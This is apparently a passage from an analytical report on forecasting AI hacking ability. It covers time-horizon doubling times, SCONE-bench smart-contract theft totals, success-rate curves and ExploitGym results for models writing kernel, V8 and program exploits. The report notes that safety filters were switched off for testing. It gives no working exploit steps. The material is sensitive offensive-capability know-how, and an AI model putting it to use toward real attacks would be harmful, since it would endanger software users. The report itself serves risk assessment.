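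In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Developers began releasing reasoning models then, which work through a problem at length before they answer. To check whether the 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model, AISI left out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

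This check is useful because a line through so few points could easily depend on one of them. But it tests only the choice of models. The human times, the selection of tasks and the token limit stay the same in every re-run, so the check would not reveal an error in any of them. Even the narrow range of doubling times, from 5.0 down to 4.1 months, implies anywhere from 28-fold to 58-fold growth over two years.

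Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, did substantially better than either the 8-month or the 4.7-month trend had implied. It is hard to say how much better, because the suite's tasks were too short to show the models' limits. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth too once AISI lifted the limit.

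So the results put a lower bound on how capable these models are, but hardly an upper one. The six long tasks also have the fewest timed human attempts, and a different six might have been harder or easier for AI. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. In METR's software data, adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 to 4.0 months.

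As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no posts announcing a newer doubling time for hacking. But in a mid-2026 post, AISI found that raising the compute limit changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. The 4.7-month doubling time therefore applies to the 2.5-million-token limit and might have been different at another limit.

Models kept improving. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack. But AISI doesn't calculate horizons from its ranges, because it has too few of them.

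"The Last Ones", an older range, is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI estimates would take an expert roughly 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That result is not enough to put the model's 50% horizon somewhat above 20 hours, because one task cannot show how success rates fall as tasks get longer. The attempts also used up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit used for the horizon figures. The earlier version of the model did worse, so it is also debatable which release date to plot the result against.

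### What first solve times do to the trend

The human times are the weakest part of the hacking studies. Cybench's first solve times come from the fastest teams, whereas METR timed individual professionals. A reader of Peters's study pointed out that this makes Cybench's times hard to compare with others, and Peters agreed. Peters had also used Cybench's times as a reference when estimating human times for the other puzzles. He thought this could help explain why the best hacking horizon was 6 minutes, while METR's software horizon was about an hour.

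This kind of bias always affects the horizon but doesn't necessarily affect the doubling time. If a typical expert takes three times as long as the winning team on every puzzle, correcting for this would triple every horizon, for example from 6 minutes to 18. The line on the logarithmic chart would move up without getting steeper.

The doubling time changes if the ratio between a typical expert's time and the winners' time depends on how hard the puzzle is. For example, a typical expert might need twice as long as the winners on a puzzle the winners solve in 10 minutes, but four times as long on one that takes them 100 minutes. The corrected times would be 20 and 400 minutes, so a tenfold rise in the original horizon would become a 20-fold rise, and a doubling time of 5 months would become about 3.8 months.

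Strong teams could produce such a pattern by splitting a long puzzle among several people. But teams may also leave the hardest puzzles until late in the competition, so the recorded time includes hours spent on other things. This would have the opposite effect, and the true doubling time would then be longer than 5 months. We can't tell which effect is stronger without timed individual attempts at the same puzzles.

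Lyptus's use of professionals should have reduced the problem, and it may have changed the scale considerably. Cybench's first solve times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, a 750-fold spread. The online summary of the Lyptus study gives a range of 37 minutes to 6.3 hours for Cybench, a tenfold spread. Part of the difference may come from using only some of the tasks. But if professionals judge that the easy puzzles take longer than their first solve times and the hard ones take less, then progress from one end of Cybench to the other amounts to far fewer doublings than in Peters's study.

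The same sensitivity appears outside security. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems, using the five fastest human solvers of each problem as the baseline. Individual horizons depended on the choice of human baseline, and the trend had only seven points. The paper calls its doubling time a "compact descriptive statistic rather than a stable law of progress", a description that also fits the hacking figures.

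### Small differences over two years

Growth over m months is a factor of 2^(m/T), where T is the doubling time. Because T is in the exponent, modest differences in its estimate produce large differences in forecasts. Over 24 months, a doubling time of 8 months gives three doublings, or 8-fold growth. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives 5.1 doublings, or about 34-fold growth.

Starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the first figure gives tasks of about 2 hours and the second gives tasks of about 9 hours. AISI's own estimate moved from one to the other within three months. Errors in the doubling time also shift forecast dates. Growing from a 6-minute horizon to a full week (168 hours) takes 10.7 doublings, so each month added to the doubling time delays the forecast date by almost 11 months.

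Much of the spread comes from the choice of starting year. From the same data, Lyptus got a doubling time of 9.8 months for the period since 2019 and 5.7 months for the period since 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes a similar difference in METR's software results, where the horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 but every 131 days since 2023. If growth had followed a single exponential curve, the starting year would make no difference beyond noise. The rate must therefore have changed, and a forecaster has to decide which rate to use.

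A good argument for using the recent rate is that reasoning models are trained differently, so the 2019 models, which could barely use a terminal, are weak evidence of what that training will do next. But a forecaster who picks the starting date after looking at the chart can always find a steeper stretch, and shorter stretches contain fewer models. The choice of starting date may partly explain AISI's change from 8 to 4.7 months, because AISI gives a starting point of late 2024 for the second figure and none for the first. A sensible forecast would use the recent rate as its main case and keep the slower one as a real possibility.

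The statistical uncertainty in a doubling time is large even when the starting year is fixed. METR's estimate of 131 days has a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Over two years, doubling every 107 days gives about 113-fold growth, while doubling every 161 days gives about 23-fold. This interval is for software tasks, where METR has timed human attempts. An interval for hacking that also allowed for errors in the estimated human times would have to be wider.

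### Counting stolen dollars

Anthropic has published much shorter doubling times for the amount of money a model can steal, a measure that doesn't use human hours. Late in 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues introduced SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that attackers stole from between 2020 and 2025. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. A model gets a contract's code and an hour to write an exploit, which the researchers run on a simulated copy of the blockchain. The exploit succeeds only if it gains the attacker at least 0.1 units of the chain's currency. The researchers add up how much each model steals, taking the best of eight attempts.

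A benchmark that asks models to steal from smart contracts is closer to exploit writing than a crash benchmark, since the model has to find a flaw and profit from it. To guard against memorised answers, the researchers based the trend only on contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Over a year, the amount stolen in simulation doubled about every 1.3 months.

Cheng and colleagues updated the result in May 2026, using 12 contracts from after 1 January. They give a doubling time of 1.1 months for models before Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.7 months for those since. They attribute the 1.1 figure to the original post, but that post gives 1.3 months. Mythos Preview took $35 million, and the next best model took about $20 million.

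A doubling time of three weeks can't be compared with AISI's 4.7 months, because a doubling time depends mostly on the unit measured. In the original study, Xiao and colleagues found that AI agents went from exploiting 2% of the recent contracts to 56% in one year, while their takings rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million. These results give three doubling times for the same agents and contracts. The takings rose 920-fold, which is almost ten doublings, or one every 1.2 months. The success rate rose 28-fold, which is 4.8 doublings, or one every 2.5 months. The odds of success rose 62-fold, doubling every two months.

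Dollar totals grow faster because contracts hold very different sums. Two contracts in the original study account for 92% of the money models took. The researchers found no meaningful link between an exploit's complexity and its revenue, which depended mainly on how much the contract held at the time. Exploiting one more contract may therefore add almost nothing to a model's total or multiply it, and the size of the increase is a poor guide to how much harder that contract was to exploit.

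The same happened with the updated set. Mythos Preview led largely because it was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts, including Makina, which no other model exploited. With so few targets, one contract with a large balance can change the overall trend.

Xiao and colleagues still argue for measuring the money stolen, because attackers care about how much they can steal, not how many bugs they solve, and because a success rate can hide real differences in skill. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both succeeded on one contract, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by also draining other pools of money with the same weakness. The amount stolen is very useful for estimating possible losses, but it obscures the chance that a model can exploit a given bug, which is what a success rate expresses.

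Xiao and colleagues expected the doubling to level off eventually. Cheng and colleagues repeated the prediction in May 2026 and noted that this had evidently not happened yet. The total taken from any fixed set of contracts must level off, because the contracts hold a fixed amount of money. Another year of doubling every 0.7 months would multiply Mythos Preview's $35 million about 145,000-fold, to about $5 trillion from 12 contracts. Mythos Preview has already exploited all 12, so a better model could only raise the total by taking more from each.

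## From a doubling time to a success rate on one hard task

A forecaster can use a doubling time to predict a model's horizon. To estimate the model's chance of exploiting a particular bug, the forecaster also needs a curve that converts the horizon and the task's length into a probability of success. The two best-known curves give nearly the same probabilities for tasks shorter than the horizon, but for tasks far longer than it, where a forecast for a hard exploit has to start, their probabilities can differ by a factor of more than 100 million.

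### The logistic curve

METR's logistic curve is easiest to use for forecasting when written in doublings:

log-odds of success = b × log2(h / t)

As before, h is the 50% horizon and t is the human time, so log2(h / t) is the number of doublings between them. The slope b is how much the log-odds rise each time the horizon doubles, and it equals METR's β times 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

With a doubling time of T months, the horizon doubles m/T times in m months, which gives

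log-odds after m months = log-odds today + b × m/T

So the log-odds rise linearly over time. With b = 0.693 and a doubling time of 4.7 months, they rise by 0.147 a month, which means the odds of success grow by about 16% a month.

The line is straight only if the horizon keeps growing exponentially. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared four models of how ability grows, including one that levels off and two that can accelerate. All four fitted METR's recent data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

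The value 0.693 is convenient because each doubling of the horizon then doubles the odds, and the formula reduces to h / (h + t). Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a reason to expect roughly this value. Suppose a task is as hard as its hardest part, and longer tasks have more parts. We can represent an attempt by drawing one random number for each part of the task and, for the AI model, a quantity of numbers that depends on its ability. The model succeeds if the largest number is one of its own. Every number is equally likely to be the largest, so the model's chance of success is its share of all the numbers drawn, which is the formula above. When Hilton ran METR's code, the fitted slopes for 14 AI models lay between 0.49 and 0.78. Most were a little under 0.693, as would happen if there were errors in the human times.

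### The half-life model

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, proposes a simpler curve. It assumes that a model has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, counted in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

success rate = 2^(−t / h)

A model with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work, because doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Doubling the model's time horizon takes the square root of the success rate, so a chance of 1 in 256 becomes 1 in 16.

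We would expect a constant failure rate if a task were a chain of independent steps and any failed step ended the attempt. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that the horizon is then inversely proportional to the error rate per step, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at the same intervals.

Ord's main argument for the half-life curve was that it fitted METR's results roughly as well as the logistic curve did, while using one free parameter instead of two. Hilton objected that the constant failure rate leaves out an AI's ability to recover from small errors, but conceded that the logistic derivation leaves out failures on the easier parts of a task. Ord replied that the constant rate was a first approximation and that better statistical models would probably beat it.

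### A 96-hour task

Suppose an exploit would take a human expert 96 hours and the best model has a 50% horizon of 3 hours, as on Lyptus's tasks in February 2026. The task is 32 times as long as the horizon, so the horizon must double five times to reach 96 hours. The dates below use AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, and the logistic curve has b = 0.693.

| Date | 50% horizon | Logistic curve | Half-life curve |
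|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 3 hours | 3% | about 2 in 10 billion |
| July 2026 | 6 hours | 6% | about 1 in 66,000 |
| November 2026 | 12 hours | 11% | 0.4% |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 20% | 6% |
| September 2027 | 48 hours | 33% | 25% |
| January 2028 | 96 hours | 50% | 50% |
| June 2028 | 192 hours | 67% | 71% |

Both curves reach 50% in January 2028 because the horizon is defined by a 50% success rate. A forecaster who only wants to know when success becomes as likely as failure can therefore ignore the choice of curve. But for an attacker who can try many times, the small probabilities at the top of the table matter most. If attempts are independent, an even chance of at least one success takes about 23 attempts when each has a 3% chance, and about three billion when each has a chance of 2 in 10 billion.

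The timetable is only an illustration, and leading models are already ahead of it. Its 50% horizon reaches 12 hours in November 2026, but Mythos Preview was solving AISI's 12-hour task on every attempt by April.

An error in the horizon changes the half-life curve's prediction by a much larger factor than the logistic curve's. According to METR (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon on software tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Across that interval, the logistic curve gives a success rate between 2% and 18% on a 96-hour task, while the half-life curve gives one between 1 in 8 quadrillion and 4%. If the half-life curve is right, nobody can measure a horizon precisely enough to forecast success on such a task several doublings ahead.

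The logistic estimate also depends on the slope. At a 3-hour horizon, it ranges from 2% to 8% across Hilton's fitted slopes. These slopes all come from METR's tasks, which are mostly software and research work, so the slope for exploit writing could be steeper or shallower than any of them.

### Why results at 50% and 80% do not settle it

The 80% horizon may not be enough to choose between the curves, because they predict similar ratios of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. On the logistic curve with b = 0.693, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, a ratio of 4. On the half-life curve, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, a ratio of about 3.1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues reported horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 3.9. Ord considered this close enough to the half-life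 curve's 3.1, given the noise.

The reported ratio is also partly circular. METR reads both horizons off the same fitted logistic curve and warns that the 80% figure is not a fully independent estimate. Because the curve has only two parameters, better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

Comparing raw success rates would avoid this problem, but the two curves are less than five percentage points apart on every task shorter than the horizon. On a task a quarter as long as the horizon, they give success rates of 80% and 84%. Telling these rates apart reliably would take about 700 independent tasks whose human times were known exactly. METR has about 230 tasks of all lengths. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that only about 80% of METR's estimated human times are within a factor of four of the true time.

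Long tasks would be much more informative. At four times the horizon, the curves give success rates of 20% and 6%, and a few dozen tasks would be enough to tell which is closer. But Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, so those tasks would have to be about 48 hours long, and METR has none longer than 30 hours.

With so few long tasks, the results on easy tasks largely determine the forecast for hard ones. METR showed this by counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours, because the occasional failures on trivial tasks had made the logistic curve shallower. For a 96-hour task, the success rate implied by these horizons falls from about 22% to about 10%, even though the changed results are strictly better.

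### Later tests of the half-life model

Human results gave an early reason to doubt a constant failure rate. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would imply only 0.4% success on the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, because it halves the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes, or that the average might mix people of different ability.

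Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which medical statisticians and engineers use when the risk of failure changes over time. Written with the 50% horizon, it is

success rate = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

This is the half-life curve when k is 1. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so a model that has not failed in the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 and dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate.

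With k = 0.6, the success rate on the 96-hour task at a 3-hour horizon is 0.4% instead of 2 in 10 billion. After three doublings, to a 24-hour horizon, the success rate is 20%, the same as on the logistic curve.

But the data can't separate the Weibull curve from the logistic curve either. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fit better for seven AI models and the logistic fit better for the other seven. The two fits were nearly identical where success rates were between 20% and 80%. METR tested a wider range of curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curves to the rest, and predicting the results on the omitted family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best, and the Weibull curve did about as well as most of the other logistic versions.

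Setting k to 0.82 gives the Weibull curve the same 50% and 80% horizons as the logistic curve in the example. At a 3-hour horizon, the logistic curve still gives a 3% success rate on the 96-hour task, but the Weibull curve gives about 1 in 130,000. Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible before looking at the data, but writes that "the data doesn't tell us which to favour". Ord was discussing how to estimate very high success rates, but the same difficulty applies to very low ones.

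A falling failure rate in the fitted curve also doesn't prove that models fail less as they get further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that any logistic curve with b of 0.693 or less is identical to a mixture of half-life curves. Each task could have its own constant failure rate per hour, much lower for some tasks than for others. On average, the longer tasks that a model solves are those with low failure rates, so the failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original proposal.

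Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty, because if they do, a model will tend to solve a given task every time or never. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to estimate how the failure rate changes within tasks, and found no evidence that it falls. For most leading models, the estimates suggested that it rises, but that result disappeared for all ten leading models in METR's newer data when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

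These estimates also assume that the beginning of a long task is as easy as a short task. Zhao tested this on chains of simple arithmetic, where a 48-step task begins with the same steps as a 24-step one. The small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48 steps. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Arithmetic chains are very different from exploit writing, but the experiment shows that a forecaster can't simply treat a 96-hour task as 32 three-hour tasks in a row.

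### One task and the average task

The mixture matters a great deal when estimating the chance of success on a single bug. In the example, the logistic curve gives an average success rate of 3% over all 96-hour tasks. If Zhao's mixture of half-lives produces that average, hardly any individual task has a success rate near 3%. The model would have less than a 1% chance on about 87% of the tasks and better than an even chance on about 2%.

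Moss measured how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty for AI in METR's data. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. That difference equals 2.2 doublings, or 10 to 11 months at AISI's pace. So even if the trend and the 96-hour figure are exactly right, AI could easily reach a 50% success rate on one particular exploit as early as March 2027 or as late as December 2028. About a third of tasks would fall outside this range.

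METR's statistician Alex Barry replied that part of this spread comes from errors in the estimated human times, so the true differences between tasks are smaller. This correction matters less for forecasting an exploit that nobody has written yet, because the forecaster also has to estimate the human time and will make similar errors.

Item response theory, the method that exam designers use, avoids some of these errors by estimating difficulty from the models' own results. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, applied its two-parameter formula to METR's tasks, Cybench and three other benchmarks:

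log-odds of success = a × (θ − d)

Here θ is the AI model's ability and d is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The parameter a, called discrimination, measures how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. The researchers collected each model's successes and failures, then estimated the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explained them.

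The resulting scale has no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues compared the difficulties of METR's tasks with their human times. Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. They used this relationship to convert model abilities into horizons, which doubled about every six months. This supports METR's trend, but the check isn't fully independent because METR's human times set the scale.

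Under the same conversion, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to 0.85 units of ability. METR's tasks had a slope (a) of 3.92, so a doubling raises the log-odds of success on one such task by 3.3, which multiplies the odds by about 28. On the average curve in the worked example, a doubling only multiplies the odds by two. The true figure for METR's tasks is probably lower than 28, because Liu and colleagues counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least half of its attempts and as failed otherwise, which makes the change look sharper. The slope varies between benchmarks, and for GDPval, a collection of office and professional tasks, it was 1.10, so a doubling multiplies the odds by 2.5.

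*BRIDGE* works much less well for exploits that no model has written. Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that no model had solved. On the remaining tasks, 92.3% of its time estimates were within a factor of two of the first solve times, although the R² was only 0.45. When every model fails a task, raising its estimated difficulty always improves the fit, so the data set a lower limit on the difficulty but no upper limit. Counting a success rate below one half as a failure also discards occasional successes that might have set an upper limit.

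### How little a few attempts reveal

If a model fails all 20 attempts at an exploit, the result is compatible with any true success rate from zero to about 14%. At a rate of 14%, 20 straight failures would still happen about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.049). Dividing three by the number of failures approximates this upper limit, giving 15% here. Testers therefore need about 300 failures in a row to show that a rate is below 1%.

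A true success rate of 14%, 1% or 0.1% is compatible with 20 failures, but on the logistic curve with b = 0.693, these rates give forecasts that differ by years. A model at 14% is 2.6 doublings away from a 50% success rate, or about a year at 4.7 months per doubling. At 1% it is 6.6 doublings away, or about two and a half years, and at 0.1% it is almost four years away.

A single success in 20 attempts still leaves a wide range of forecasts. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0.13% to 25%, so a 50% success rate could be from under 8 months to almost four years away. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts at exploiting Firefox, so its true success rate could have been anywhere within a 30-fold range, even if the attempts were independent.

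Testers could check the curves themselves with a manageable number of attempts. If the logistic figure of 3% were right for a given 96-hour task, a model would fail all of 20 attempts 54% of the time, but all of 100 attempts only 5% of the time. One genuine success would practically rule out the half-life curve's 2 in 10 billion. However, 100 attempts at the same bug would test only that bug. If the 3% is an average over a few tasks that the model nearly always solves and many that it never solves, testers need about 100 different bugs.

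METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. Measuring a 1% success rate is just as hard. If the scoring program wrongly accepts one attempt in 100, a model that can't write the exploit at all will appear to succeed 1% of the time. Failures can also be misleading because, as AISI notes, measured success rates depend on how much compute the testers allow.

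Testing many bugs gives a much more precise average. Mythos Preview's 12 successes on 193 Linux kernel bugs in ExploitGym have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 11%. A forecaster can start the straight line from this measured rate and skip the estimate of human hours. With b = 0.693, the odds of 12 to 181 would become even after about four doublings, or 18 months. This forecast applies to the bugs as a group under ExploitGym's test conditions. Its slope comes from software tasks, and nobody has yet measured the slope for exploits.

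## Whether crash reproduction predicts exploit writing

CyberGym scores can predict exploit success only if models' ability to exploit bugs improves by a predictable amount as they get better at triggering them. *ExploitGym* (Wang et al., May 2026) can be used to check this, because most of its bugs in ordinary programs come from CyberGym, but the task is to write a working exploit rather than cause a crash. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the CyberGym score rose from about 74% to 83%, while successful exploits in ExploitGym rose from 15 to 157.

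### How ExploitGym works

ExploitGym has 898 real vulnerabilities, all since patched: 520 in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 in the V8 browser engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, the model receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it, but by default not the patch. Producing such an input is the task in CyberGym, so that work is already done when an ExploitGym task begins.

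The target runs on a separate machine or container and holds a secret string that only code with forbidden privileges can read. The model can attack the target as often as it likes and reset it after a crash. In the standard test, the model gets one two-hour attempt per bug, with the main mitigations off. OpenAI and Anthropic switched off their safety filters for the test under programmes for approved security researchers.

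Submitting the right string counts as a success only if a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and judges that the exploit used the intended flaw. This check is needed because old software usually has several flaws, and some are easier to exploit than the one in the task. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human reviewers on 58 successful attacks. The judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the reviewers on all 58, while the one built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted two exploits of unrelated bugs.

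Only the Claude judge scored the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview runs, so their totals are probably a little high. The reviewers had rejected 28 of the 58 attacks, which puts the judge's false acceptance rate at about 7%. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes and one or two of Opus 4.6's 15 would be wrong, which is too few to affect any comparison below.

One V8 task shows how far a crash can be from an exploit. The supplied input crashed only a debugging version of the engine and produced a harmless error message in the normal version. Starting from that input, GPT-5.4 still achieved code execution when the engine's usual defences were switched off, but not when they were on. The bug was first reported in October 2025, after the model's training data ended, so the model had not simply memorised a solution.

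### Results by model and type of software

The table gives successes under the standard conditions. The "any flaw" column counts every time a model retrieved the secret string, whichever bug it used. For the last column, Wang and colleagues switched the mitigations on and re-ran the bugs each model had already exploited.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Success rate | Any flaw | Mitigations on |
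|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 17.5% | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 13.4% | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 6.0% | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 1.7% | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 1.3% | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.8% | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.4% | 11 | 0 |

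V8 was about as hard to exploit as ordinary programs for Mythos Preview and the two GPT models. Mythos Preview exploited 20.5% of the bugs in V8 and 20.6% of those in ordinary programs, and the GPT models did slightly better on V8. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder, but the exploit counts for V8 are lower mainly because its set of bugs is only about a third as large.

Results differ much more between models on kernel bugs. Mythos Preview exploited 12 and GPT-5.5 exploited 22, while no other model exploited more than one. Kernel memory is shared with everything else running on the machine, which makes its layout hard to predict. Many kernel bugs also depend on timing that an attacker can't fully control, and a crash leaves little information behind. The GPT series went from one success to 22 in the seven weeks between the releases of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also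 did better than Mythos Preview here despite being behind overall, although a gap of ten on 193 bugs could be chance.

In V8, the models did better on bugs that people reported than on bugs that automated testing found. People tend to report the flaws that matter, whereas automated testing turns up many crashes that may not be exploitable. A benchmark with more human-reported bugs would have given every model a higher success rate without any change in ability.

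The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is unusually well controlled, because Anthropic ran both models in the same version of its own coding harness, with maximum reasoning and the same judge. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that all models also ran with identical prompts, but according to Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. That file could account for some of the tenfold difference, but probably not most of it.

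### Unintended flaws, refusals and early stopping

Mythos Preview exploited a bug other than the task's intended one in 69 of its 226 successful attacks, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of its 210. Usually the model had found a more useful bug near the intended one. Less often, it abandoned the intended bug as unworkable and searched the program for another, sometimes by running its own automated tests.

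A forecaster has to decide whether to count attacks that succeed through a flaw other than the intended one. Counting them gives a higher success rate, which is the better measure of danger from an attacker who wants to break into a particular program and can use any bug that works. A defender who needs to know how serious one bug is should use the lower rate, which counts only the intended bugs. The choice also changes the measured rate of progress. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the odds of success rose 2.4-fold on the intended bugs and 3.9-fold when any flaw counted. But from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, they rose 12-fold on the intended bugs and 8-fold when any flaw counted.

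Refusals lowered some scores even with the filters off, because models also learn to refuse during training. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, declined 23, which is few compared with the 898 bugs. With OpenAI's normal filters on, however, GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to zero. The filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the model used any tools, and the remaining attempts never got past initial exploration.

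Claude Opus 4.7 had fewer successes than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, mainly, it seems, because it gave up sooner. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each bug, compared with 67 minutes for Opus 4.6, and often stopped after concluding that the bug was not exploitable. Some of these conclusions must have been right, since many of the bugs aren't exploitable, but stronger models exploited well over a hundred bugs on which Opus 4.7 failed.

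On CyberGym, the two Opus models scored within a point of each other. From those scores alone, a forecaster would have expected about 15 exploits from Opus 4.7, but it produced seven. Chance may have contributed because the counts are so small, but persistence clearly matters more for exploits than for crashes. Reproducing a known crash is always possible in principle, so a model has less reason to give up.

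### Mitigations on, and six hours instead of two

Switching the mitigations on removed most of the successes. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 107 to 25 in ordinary programs, from 38 to 17 in V8 and from 12 to 3 in the kernel. GPT-5.5's fell from 71 to 10, from 27 to 3 and from 22 to 8 in the same three categories. GPT-5.4 kept 3 of its 54 successes, and the other four models lost all of their combined 38.

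The drop probably exaggerates the mitigations' effect. Each re-run was a new attempt, and a model that exploits a bug half the time would fail half of its re-runs even with the mitigations off. Wang and colleagues do not report a second run without the mitigations, which would have shown how many successes disappear by chance. They also did not re-run bugs on which a model had failed, so new successes could not offset those losses. Mythos Preview's 45 successes, or 5% of all the bugs, are therefore a minimum.

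Progress also looks faster with the mitigations on. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, successes rose from 54 to 120 without them (a 2.4-fold rise in odds) and from 3 to 21 with them (a 7-fold rise). The 7-fold figure is very rough because it starts from only three successes. Still, a growth rate measured without mitigations may not apply to the same programs with them on.

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 also ran with a six-hour limit per bug. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within half an hour and then gained almost nothing. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours, with no clear levelling off. The seven models together had exploited 190 different bugs in the two-hour runs, and the six-hour runs raised this to 239. Some of the additional 49 may have come from a second try rather than the longer limit.

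The tenfold gap between these two models depends on the time limit. It is 157 to 15 at two hours and would be wider at six, because the two-hour limit leaves out some of what the stronger model can do but almost nothing that the weaker one can.

### Comparing gains on CyberGym and ExploitGym

Log-odds put the two benchmarks on a common scale. The rise from 74% to 83.1% on CyberGym is a gain of 0.55, while the rise from 1.7% to 17.5% on ExploitGym is a gain of 2.5, more than four times as much. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the ExploitGym gain is about 2.0 to 3.1.

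If a forecaster in April 2026 had known Opus 4.6's scores on CyberGym and ExploitGym and Mythos Preview's score on CyberGym, they could have predicted Mythos Preview's ExploitGym score by assuming that the log-odds of success would rise equally on both benchmarks. The prediction would have been 2.9%, or 26 bugs, but Mythos Preview exploited six times as many.

The mismatch shrinks but remains under the least favourable assumptions about CyberGym. If we use Anthropic's original score of 67% for Opus 4.6 and assume a practical maximum of 90%, the CyberGym gain becomes 1.4, which is still little more than half the gain on ExploitGym.

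Nor does the explanation lie in harder targets such as browsers and kernels. In ordinary programs alone, where most of the bugs come from CyberGym itself, Mythos Preview had 107 successes and Opus 4.6 had 12, a gain of 2.4 in log-odds. The software and the kind of bug were largely the same. (For a minority of these bugs no triggering input existed, and Wang and colleagues used Opus 4.6 to write one, keeping only the bugs where that worked.)

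A rough calculation shows why better crash reproduction added so little. To get from a description to an exploit, a model has to trigger the bug and then exploit it. If success at one stage tells us nothing about success at the other, the chance of completing both is the product of the two rates:

- Opus 4.6: 0.74 × 0.023 = 1.7%
- Mythos Preview: 0.831 × 0.206 = 17%

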